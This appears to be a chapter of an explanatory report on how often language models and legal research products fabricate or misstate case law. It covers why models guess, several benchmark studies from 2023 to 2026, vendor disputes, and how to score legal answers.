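Their argument starts from the idea that a model can't reliably generate only true statements unless it can also tell them from plausible false ones. They imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random plausible errors. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives that statement more than a threshold probability. Then:

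error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are at the threshold. The second term is small when a question has many possible wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make δ small too. When both terms are small, a model that misjudged 10% of the test statements would produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

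Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from similar facts and must have seen them in training. Researchers have shown that the error rate on such facts after pretraining should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

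The page on which a decision begins is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday, so the argument fits citations well. But it does not give a percentage for ChatGPT, because it applies to a model fresh from pretraining and to facts with no pattern. A reporter's volume number does have a pattern, since it follows the year. Kalai and colleagues also reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a system that answered only from a fixed list of known facts, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

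### Why models guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce false statements. They could teach it to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a test asks for a citation and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing scores 0.30 points on average and abstaining scores zero, so developers who choose between models by their scores will favor the one that guesses.

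The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, while abstaining still scores zero. At t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake).

| Chance that the guess is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
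| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 |

With the penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right. A lawyer who wanted to see only citations with at least a 99% chance of being right would need a penalty of 99 points.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's web post *Why language models hallucinate* shows how such scoring can hide errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 on 100 questions and the newer model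 would score −4.

Two models can therefore have about the same amount of knowledge but differ greatly in how often they guess. The comparison doesn't prove that scoring caused the difference, since the models differ in other ways too.

### Questions about cases picked at random

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of legal recall, put more than 800,000 queries to four models from 2023: ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The study drew 5,000 decisions at random from each of the three levels of the federal courts, spread evenly over time and, below the Supreme Court, over regions. These models are long out of date, so their error rates are only of historical interest, but the study shows in detail which cases are hard to recall.

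The fourteen tasks ranged from confirming that a case exists to stating its holding. For nine of them, the researchers could compare the answers with existing records. On these, ChatGPT 4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time, with the other two models in between.

For the other five tasks, including stating a case's holding, the researchers asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions, since two contradictory answers cannot both be right. This method misses any mistake that a model repeats, so it gives a minimum error rate. The table shows ChatGPT 4's error rates on six tasks. The prompts for the first five included three sample answers.

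| Question about a named case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18.1% | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
| What is its citation? | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Which case does it cite? | 82.8% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| What is its central holding? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

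The low rates in the first row are weak evidence of knowledge, because every case in these questions was real and the models tended to answer yes for any case, including invented ones. ChatGPT 4 could name the Supreme Court from the citation in the question alone, because *U.S. Reports* publishes only that court's decisions. A citation to the *Federal Supplement* is much less informative, since it covers 94 district courts.

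When asked whether a higher court had affirmed or reversed a lower court's decision, ChatGPT 4 was wrong 45% to 50% of the time, about the same error rate as random guessing.

Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal as no error, which makes some figures hard to interpret. When they asked ChatGPT 4 to quote an appeals decision, its error rate was 0.1% without sample answers and 64% with them. Most likely, the model mostly declined until it had samples of what an answer should look like, although the researchers describe refusals as generally rare. Refusals may also explain why its citation error rate was lower for the district courts than for the Supreme Court, when the error rate across all tasks and models was higher.

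The models were more accurate on well-known law. Among Supreme Court cases, error rates dropped sharply for the most prominent tenth, measured by how central a case is in the citation network. The models did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest. Among the courts of appeals, they did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and on the First, Second and Third Circuits in the northeast. They did worst on the influential court for the District of Columbia, which surprised the researchers. A litigant in a district court far from the coasts was likely to get worse answers than one before the Supreme Court.

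The researchers also asked questions with false premises. When they asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled, ChatGPT 4 gave a year 53% of the time and PaLM 2 did so every time. When they asked about a dissent by a Supreme Court justice who had not dissented, 69% of the time ChatGPT 4 answered as if the justice had. Llama 2 almost never did, but this was often because it denied that the case or justice existed. People without a lawyer are especially likely to ask such questions, because they may not know the premise is wrong.

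Asking a model the same question again was a poor way to check its answer. Dahl and colleagues measured confidence by sampling ten more answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the first. Confidence was consistently too high, and differed from accuracy on average by about 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for ChatGPT 3.5, 19 for ChatGPT 4 and 42 for Llama 2. ChatGPT 4 made the fewest errors of the four, but agreement among its answers was a less reliable sign of accuracy than it was for PaLM 2.

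### Eight versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models still fabricate citations. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free ChatGPT users. They based the prompts on real court filings that contained fabricated citations, writing requests that could have produced those filings. In one, a plaintiff objects to a magistrate judge's recommendation that she pay court fees. The prompt lists her reasons and tells the model to cite relevant cases.

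The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and CourtListener, a free one. They counted only fabricated citations, including those that joined the name of one case to the reference for another.

The fabrication rate was around 25% for GPT-3.5 and fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. It rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain a rise of that size (p = 0.001). Newer versions still fabricated far less often than GPT-3.5, but the rate had stopped falling steadily.

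All these figures are lower bounds on the share of bad citations. A real case with the right name and number passed the test even if it did not support the point, the quotation was false or the pincite gave the wrong page. An answer that cited *Sommer v. Kridel* as deciding who keeps the deposit would have counted as correct.

The researchers do not mention web search when describing the experiment. If the newer models could search, their figures do not strictly measure citing from memory, and the comparison between versions would reflect changes in tools as well as recall.

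A lower fabrication rate also doesn't reduce the amount of checking proportionally, because newer models put more citations in each document and a reader can't tell in advance which ones are false. Suppose a document has 20 citations and errors are independent. The chance of at least one fabrication is about 22% at GPT-4o's rate (1 − 0.9877²⁰) and about 74% at GPT-5.1's. In practice, errors may cluster in a few documents, which would lower both figures.

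Newer models also cite less familiar cases. Half of the decisions that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. A less familiar case may suit the facts better than a landmark, but an experienced lawyer is less likely to recognize it and has to look it up. The move to less familiar cases probably doesn't explain GPT-5.1's higher fabrication rate, because the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and included the release with the fewest fabrications.

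### Why 58% and 1.23% can both be right

The figures from *Large Legal Fictions* and from the drafting test measure different things, so they can differ without contradicting each other. Dahl and colleagues chose the cases and divided the number of wrong answers by the number of questions. In the drafting test, the model chose the cases, and Liu and colleagues divided the number of fabricated citations by the number of citations it produced.

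Suppose a model reliably remembers 400 out of 1,000 decisions. If someone asks it about all 1,000 and it guesses wrong on the other 600, its error rate is 60%. If it writes a brief and cites only from the 400, none of its citations are fabricated. Models do sometimes cite cases they don't reliably remember, but when they can choose which cases to cite, they can favor ones they have seen often.

Both studies tested GPT-3.5, though perhaps not the same version. When asked for the citation of a named federal case, without being shown sample answers, it was wrong 68% to 75% of the time. In the drafting test, it fabricated around a quarter of its citations.

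The studies also count different errors. A wrong author or a wrong holding adds to the 58% but not to the 1.23%. The 58% comes from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and the 1.23% from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so part of the gap may be real progress.

Asking a model to find support for an argument is closer to the drafting test. Users who ask what a particular obscure case decided should expect a higher error rate than the drafting figures suggest, because their questions are closer to those in *Large Legal Fictions*.

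### Recovering the cases a court relied on

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, set a harder task. They took 1,000 US court opinions from the past decade and wrote 23,646 questions of five kinds. A model had to:

- name the authorities that the court cited, given a description of the dispute;
- complete a partial list of those authorities;
- find and correct errors in citations;
- name the case that matches a set of anonymized facts;
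- judge whether a cited case is the right one and, if not, name the right one.

None of the 21 models scored above 7 out of 100 on either of the first two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best scores, 6.80 for naming the authorities and 6.35 for completing the list.

These scores measure how closely the model's citations match the court's, so they do not show that 93% of the citations were fabricated. Each score combines the share of the court's authorities that the model named with the share of the model's citations that match the court's. If the court cited 20 cases and the model listed 10, of which one matched, the shares are 5% and 10% and the combined score is 6.7. The other nine might be invented, or they might be real cases that would have served just as well. A lawyer given the same description would not reproduce the court's list either, and the study reports no human score.

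Chen and colleagues examined low-scoring responses to the two list tasks and the task with anonymized facts. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of these responses named a specific case or citation instead of abstaining. For GPT-5 mini, the share was 89%. The prompt encouraged this by telling the model to act as a legal research expert and list the citations directly.

The researchers then told three small open models not to guess if they were uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B abstained in 37% of its low-scoring responses, Qwen3-14B in 30%, and Mistral 7B in under 2%. The share of correct citations stayed near zero. Such an instruction is easy to add and may prevent some fabrications, but it has little effect on some models and can't supply a citation that the model never learned.

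Models scored much higher when they only had to check a case that someone else had cited, and Chen and colleagues conclude that verification is easier than recall. That is plausible, but the models' ranking gives reason for doubt. A DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored almost zero at naming authorities but beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 91 to 70 at judging whether a case was the right one. A model that small is unlikely to know more case law than Claude, so its high score may come from a habit of answering in a certain way. GPT-4o mini graded the answers and may also have made errors.

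### Statutes and precedents in Japan

If rarity causes fabrication, models should make fewer mistakes with statutes, because textbooks and judgments often mention the articles of a major code. Results from Japan are consistent with this. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus answer 21 essay questions from the exam under three kinds of prompt. A law graduate then checked every reference to a law or precedent in the 189 answers.

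Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were false, compared with 381 (14.8%) of 2,575 mentions of statutes. A mention counted as false if it gave a name or number that matched nothing real, or a quotation that contradicted its source, so this count is broader than the one in the ChatGPT drafting test.

The true gap in memory is probably somewhat smaller. For a third of the answers, the prompt included the text of relevant statutes, so the models could copy some references instead of recalling them. Claude 3 Opus got 5.1% of all its legal references wrong with that text and 17.6% with sample answers but no statutes.

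When given no samples or statutes, o3 made 681 references, about 32 per answer, and 35% were false. GPT-4o made 103, of which 12% were false. But the law professors who graded the essays gave GPT-4o lower marks, so a low rate of false references does not guarantee a good answer.

### Models from 2025

Fan and colleagues also tested newer models on legal questions. In their main test, a model answers a question, then two follow-up questions, and must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge looks up the sources and counts a claim as false if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. The table gives the results for 100 legal conversations in which the models had no web search.

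| Model | False claims |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no extended reasoning | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% |

These rates are several times GPT-5.1's 6.57% in the drafting test, largely because the judge also counted citations that misrepresented an authority. Across the subject areas in the study, citations that failed to support the claim were far more common than wrong references. The judge also makes mistakes. In a check that used answers about research papers rather than law, it agreed with human readers about 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

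Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.2 overall, but low effort gave a better result (28.8%) than medium. Error rates on the legal questions rose in later turns of a conversation, partly because models repeat false references from their own earlier replies. A user who discovers a fabricated case may therefore do better to start a new conversation.

A model's rate of false claims depends on both how much it doesn't know and how readily it guesses. A tester can measure guessing alone by taking the questions the model didn't answer correctly and calculating the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, that share is 99% for o4-mini (75 out of 76) and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (26 out of 78).

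gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% of all the test questions wrong. The 33% figure is higher because its calculation leaves out the questions the model got right.

The two models got almost the same share of questions right, so a model can guess much less often and lose little accuracy. A low rate of guessing is valuable in legal work because a lawyer can act on "I can't find a case" but may lose time or credibility over an invented one. However, it doesn't show how much case law a model remembers, and a model that abstains on separate questions may not do so in a long brief. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more often on short factual questions than in long open-ended answers.

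## Answering with access to a legal database

Most of the fabricated citations in the previous section came from models that had no database to search. Commercial legal research products let a model search a collection of real decisions before it answers, which reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In a 2024 test of three such products, between 17% and 33% of answers, depending on the product, contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. By November 2026, the best AI agents (models that choose and run their own searches) answered 56% of a set of difficult research questions completely and with valid sources.

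### From a question to an answer with links

A typical product works in four steps:

1. The software turns the user's question into one or more searches.
2. It ranks the passages in the database and keeps the best matches.
3. It gives those passages to a language model along with the question.
4. The model drafts an answer, with links from its statements to the sources.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) collected examples of errors at each step in products sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that have long dominated American legal research. The examples date from the first half of 2024.

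A search can miss the right case when it targets the wrong legal issue. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit against an airline over a fatal plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, found material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent disputes. The answer depended on the law of negligence, which covers harm caused by carelessness, and a lawyer would have identified that issue before searching.

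The search can also rank passages from the wrong court or about the wrong law above more relevant ones. When the researchers asked about a deadline under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in the tax court. In another answer, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research gave a Ninth Circuit panel's ruling that a larger group of judges on the same court had since overruled.

An answer can state overruled law even when the search finds the right case. In one answer to the researchers, Lexis+ AI stated that police may search a car without a warrant if the driver fails to produce identification. It took this rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* A court usually has to describe a rule before rejecting it, so the overruling decision contains a clear statement of the old law.

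The model may also mistake a party's words for the court's. *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007) concerned property in the online game *Second Life*. According to AI-Assisted Research, the court recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they created, but the passage it relied on describes an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

A link can lead to a real decision that does not support the claim it is cited for. Lexis+ AI, for example, confused the "equity clean-up" doctrine with the "clean hands" doctrine. Equity clean-up lets a court settle related legal issues along with the ones it is already hearing, while clean hands denies help to someone who has acted in bad faith. The case Lexis+ AI linked to discusses only clean hands.

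AI-Assisted Research sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after drafting the text and left out any case that Westlaw had marked with a red flag. If so, readers saw the outdated rule without the citation that would have warned them about it.

### Why similar wording is not legal relevance

The simplest search software ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Suppose someone asks whether a shop must pay a customer who slipped on a grape. The rule they need may mention only a "possessor of land", an "invitee" and a "dangerous condition". Because the rule shares no important words with the question, the software may rank it below a contract dispute over a shipment of grapes.

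*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng et al., 2025) tests this problem with about 10,000 examples, each containing a question, the passage of law that helps to answer it, and the answer. Some questions come from the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify, and the rest are about state housing statutes. Software that searched by matching words performed poorly at finding the right passages.

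Results improved when a language model first wrote out its reasoning about the question and the search used that text as well. For the grape, the model might write that the case concerns a business's duty to keep its premises safe for visitors, which is much closer to the wording of the rule. The researchers note that their questions cover only bar exam subjects and housing law, so the results may not hold for every kind of legal research. They treat finding the relevant law and applying it as separate reasoning skills. A high score on tax cases when the model is given the statute is therefore weak evidence that the model could have found the statute itself.

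More advanced software uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find passages whose numbers are close to those of the question. This can find a rule worded differently from the question, but it can also retrieve passages that are only superficially similar. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short opinion used the word "judge" nine times.

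Even software that understood every passage perfectly would need information from outside the text. These three decisions all resemble the question from the New Jersey tenant who left early:

| Decision | What makes it look relevant | Why it doesn't control the answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Joyce v. Bauman* (1934) | Whether a landlord must look for a new tenant | The New Jersey Supreme Court overruled it on this point in 1977 |
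| *29 Holding Corp. v Diaz* (2004) | The same issue | It comes from a New York court |
| *Central Jersey Properties v. Peng Shang* (2021) | A tenant who left with four months remaining | It is unpublished and binds only the parties |

Search software can use the court, date and later history of a case to filter or reorder its results, but only if the database records them and the software can identify which state's law applies. Another difficulty, according to Magesh and colleagues, is that a model may have seen a general rule so often in training that it follows it even when the retrieved passage contains an exception.

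### The Stanford test of commercial products

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, also measured how often these products made errors. They wrote or collected 202 questions and preregistered them, which means they filed them with an outside organization before the test so that they could not choose questions according to the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

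The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves. They tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and AI-Assisted Research in late May. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without a database.

An answer was correct if it was relevant and contained nothing false, even if it addressed only part of the question. A correct answer was also grounded if its key statements cited legal documents that supported them and applied to the question. For example, an answer that the US Constitution protects the right to same-sex marriage is correct and grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established that right. The same answer citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but "misgrounded".

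The study counts an answer as a "hallucination" if it is incorrect or misgrounded, so its hallucinations include many answers that cite only real cases. It counts an answer as incomplete if the product refused to respond or gave correct information without citations.

| Product | Accurate and grounded | Incomplete | Error | Errors as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
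| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column shows the error rate with incomplete answers excluded. Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall error rate as Lexis+ AI only because it left so many questions unanswered. It searched articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers instead of cases and statutes, so it often lacked the necessary material.

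All three products made fewer errors than GPT-4 overall, but the direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's. Westlaw's high error rate was probably due in part to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more statements that could be false.

The products also failed for different reasons. The researchers compared each wrong answer with the documents the product had found, and recorded every cause that seemed to contribute. An error could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

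| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, wrong law or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors most often came from failing to find the right sources, whereas Westlaw's product often found useful sources but misread them. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's product. These causes are informed guesses, because the researchers could see which documents a product retrieved but not which passages it gave to the model.

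Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's product usually corrected false premises (last row), which is encouraging. In one case, the question mentioned a time limit that Congress had changed, and Lexis+ AI identified the change and cited the new provision.

### What the vendors said

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not cover AI-Assisted Research. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported critics' complaint that the study compared "apples and oranges" because it set a general research product from LexisNexis against a narrower one from Thomson Reuters. The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to AI-Assisted Research, its equivalent of the LexisNexis product. The company granted access after the study came out, and AI-Assisted Research then made about twice as many errors as either of the other two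 products.

Thomson Reuters disputed that result too. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company's internal tests showed accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it". LexisNexis told Lerner, a reporter for Law360 Pulse, that the researchers had not contacted it and that its own research showed a lower error rate. Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that companies should provide evidence when they claim their systems do not hallucinate.

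The vendors' figures could be accurate if customers ask easier questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones and acknowledge that their result is not an unbiased estimate of the error rate in everyday use. Difficult questions suited their purpose, which was to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as some advertisements implied.

In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Mike Dahn (2024), head of Westlaw product management, also objected to the word "hallucination". He argued for "errors" or "inaccuracies" because people often take "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication. His objection is reasonable for a study that also counts misread cases, but counting only fabrications can make a product sound better than it is. For example, a product that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never cite an invented case, but most of its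 citations would be useless.

The error rates describe the versions on sale in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the test and a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025. Thomson Reuters released a new version of its assistant CoCounsel in August 2025. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls it foolish to cite the study against 2026 tools, but rejects claims that any tool is free of hallucinations. It also traces how vendors softened their claims. For example, a LexisNexis blog post that once promised "Hallucination-Free" linked citations now calls them "Trustworthy".

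### Four products against lawyers

In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, a study comparing three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and OpenAI's ChatGPT with web search against a group of lawyers from a US firm. The study used 200 questions about US law from large law firms, though Vals AI dropped one because of a wording error. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

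Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Each answer's overall score was:

score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × authoritativeness + 0.1 × appropriateness

Accuracy covers the substance of the answer, authoritativeness covers the strength and validity of its sources, and appropriateness covers its clarity and presentation.

The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81%. The lawyers scored 71% on accuracy, according to a press release from Alexi on Business Wire. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal products, but the legal products scored 6 points higher on average for their sources.

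These percentages are average marks, not shares of correct answers. Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy. An answer that reached the right conclusion but contained minor errors or omissions got two. An average of 80% could therefore mean that 80% of the answers were perfect and the rest earned no points, or that only 40% were perfect and the other 60% had minor faults.

The AI products did best where a full answer needed a lot of detail. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organizations. The products explained the general rule and its exceptions and scored between 80% and 100%. The lawyers scored 18% because they covered the exceptions poorly and cited a weak case.

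The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types, particularly where context mattered. One question asked about the remedies available in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognized that it was about financial investments and scored 100%. Some AI products answered as if it were about real estate, and the AI scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

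Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions about more than one state or legal system than on the other questions, and only ChatGPT did equally well on both. On a question about which states require hospitals to use a standard form for financial assistance, none of the legal AI products found Colorado, which had recently repealed its law.

On average, the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, or 75% of the total. Vals AI reports that the AI products led by an average of 31 points where they did better, and the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they did better. If those averages covered the same sets of questions, the AI products would have led by about 21 points overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but their actual lead was 5 to 9 points. The two margins must therefore measure something else, and they are a poor guide to the typical gap.

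None of the products came from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or vLex, another large legal publisher, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. A vendor with poor results has more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may be higher than a complete set would have been. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

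### How both studies can be right

The Stanford study reported errors in up to a third of answers, while the Vals study found AI products more accurate than lawyers. Much of the apparent conflict comes from scoring. Suppose an answer reaches the right conclusion and cites some of the right sources, but makes one minor mistake and cites one source that does not support the answer. The Stanford researchers would count the whole answer as an error. In the Vals study, it could score 57%, with two of three points for accuracy, one of three for sources and full marks for presentation.

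The questions also differed. The Stanford set included questions with false premises and questions about conflicts between courts. The Vals questions represented everyday work, and each came with an instruction such as "Search federal case law". The products therefore didn't have to decide where to search, which they could have got wrong.

The studies also tested different products more than a year apart, so they don't show how much any product improved. That would require testing old and new versions on the same questions. The Stanford study didn't test lawyers, so nobody knows how many errors they would have made on its questions. A firm could reasonably conclude from the Vals study that AI would improve its first drafts, and from the Stanford study that someone still has to read the sources.

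### Agents that run their own searches

By 2026, researchers were testing agents that search repeatedly instead of answering from one set of results. Such an agent can read a case that mentions an exception, then search for that exception. *Legal Research Bench*, by Drozdov, Chen and colleagues at Vals AI (2026), tested 13 models on 413 questions written by practicing lawyers. Each model could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and read the documents it found.

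An answer passed only if it contained every element the lawyers considered necessary and its links led to the authorities it cited. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, at 42.9%. It would have scored 85.4% with partial credit.

Models did much better with access to sources. Without tools, the best model passed only 8.7% of the questions, in line with the weak results for citing from memory. But more searching did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and passed 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29.

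Three models fell short on one sample question in different ways. A trucking company in Virginia leased two refrigerated trailers from a finance company, and both broke down. The manufacturer had gone bankrupt and could not honor its warranty, so the trucking company asked whether it could stop paying the finance company. It could not, because Virginia law requires a business to keep paying under this kind of lease once it has accepted the goods. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid sources but left out one required point. Kimi K2.6 covered every point but cited nothing. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned about three-quarters of the marks with partial credit.

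Questions that required combining or reconciling several authorities were the hardest. Across all the models, 20.4% of answers to them passed, compared with 29.9% for other questions. Questions about whether a rule was still valid were no harder than average, with 28.7% of answers passing. That is encouraging after the overruled cases in the 2024 examples, though most answers still failed.

Newer models have improved on these results. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) leaderboard of November 5, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 55.77%. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 Max tied for second with 55.29%, one question behind. With only 208 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the order of the top models means little. Muse Spark cost $0.59 per question, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost $23.06 for the same score. The leaderboard does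 not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

These scores are for models with general search tools. A commercial product may use the same model with a better database and a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case, or it may limit the model to fewer searches to save money. The leaderboard therefore can't show which product a law firm should buy.

### What to ask before buying

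A buyer can ask the vendor about each weakness and then check the reply with a question whose answer is already known.

| Question for the vendor | A test to run |
|---|---|
| Which documents does the product search, and does it cover every area of law equally well? | Ask about a specialized area that the firm handles |
| How soon do new decisions and statutes appear? | Ask about a law that changed in the past month |
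| Which courts does it cover, and does it mark unpublished decisions? | Ask for binding precedent on a point where the closest case is unpublished |
| Does it check how later courts have treated a case? | Ask about an overruled case such as *Joyce v. Bauman* |
| Does it also check rules that a valid case quotes from an older one? | Ask about an overruled rule without naming the case it came from |
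| What does it do when it finds nothing suitable? | Ask for opinions by an invented judge |
| Who tested it, on which version and with what questions? | Ask for the questions and the graded answers |

A product's coverage can be narrower than its name suggests. In *Speech by The Honourable Justice Kewk Mean Luck at TechLaw.Fest 2026*, Kewk (2026) explained that the AI answers in LawNet, the Singapore Academy of Law's research service, were initially tuned for contract law. A firm that tried it only on contract questions could have overestimated the quality of its answers on other subjects.

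A warning symbol usually applies to a whole case, so a case without one can still contain a rule that is no longer law. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer from Lexis+ AI about the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. The answer cited a case that was still valid and carried a positive symbol, but it used a passage from that case describing the abandoned test.

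A buyer should also ask the same question in several ways. The testing company Resaro did this when it examined LawNet's AI for *Grounding Legal Research*, adding versions of each question with typing errors, synonyms and a different tone to see whether the answers stayed the same. All these tests are worth repeating after an update, since Lexis+ AI's answers changed even during the Stanford study.

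## Scoring an answer that rests on case law

The score of a legal answer depends on what the scorer checks. An answer with ten citations can score 90% if the cited decisions only have to exist, but 50% if they also have to support its claims and still be good law. The top three models on LegalBench, a collection of short legal tasks, were within 0.3 percentage points of each other in October 2026, but models with similar LegalBench scores differ widely on full research questions. In another test, language models chose a wrong court holding 38% to 86% of the time when the right one was not among the options.

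### One answer, four scores

Suppose that a model's answer cites ten cases to support ten claims. A checker looks up each case and applies stricter and stricter requirements.

| Requirement | Citations that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A decision exists at the cited volume and page | 9 | 90% |
| The decision also has the name given | 8 | 80% |
| It also supports the claim | 6 | 60% |
| It is also current and comes from a court that matters in this dispute | 5 | 50% |

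All four scores are accurate. The ChatGPT drafting test described earlier did not check beyond the second requirement, so it would have recorded two fabrications and no other errors. The Stanford test of commercial products would have counted the whole answer as an error.

None of the four scores shows whether the answer left out the leading case, so an answer that cited only one sound but minor decision would score 100%.

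### Multiple choice, exact match and rubrics

The tenant in *Mitchell* moved out in early February, and the landlord re-let the apartment on March 3. A tester could ask when the landlord's 30 days began and score the reply in several ways.

A multiple-choice question might offer the day of the move, the day of the re-letting and the end of the lease as answers. Marking is easy and consistent, but a random guess is right a third of the time, and the model doesn't have to find *Mitchell* or explain it.

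With exact matching, the model writes its own answer, such as "March 3", and software compares it with an answer key. The model can't pick the right answer from a list by luck, but the software would reject "when the landlord found a new tenant", which is also correct. It would also accept "March 3" with an invented citation. A correct answer can also have weak sources. In Vals AI's comparison of AI products with lawyers, both ChatGPT and the lawyers answered a 50-state question correctly but did not cite authoritative sources.

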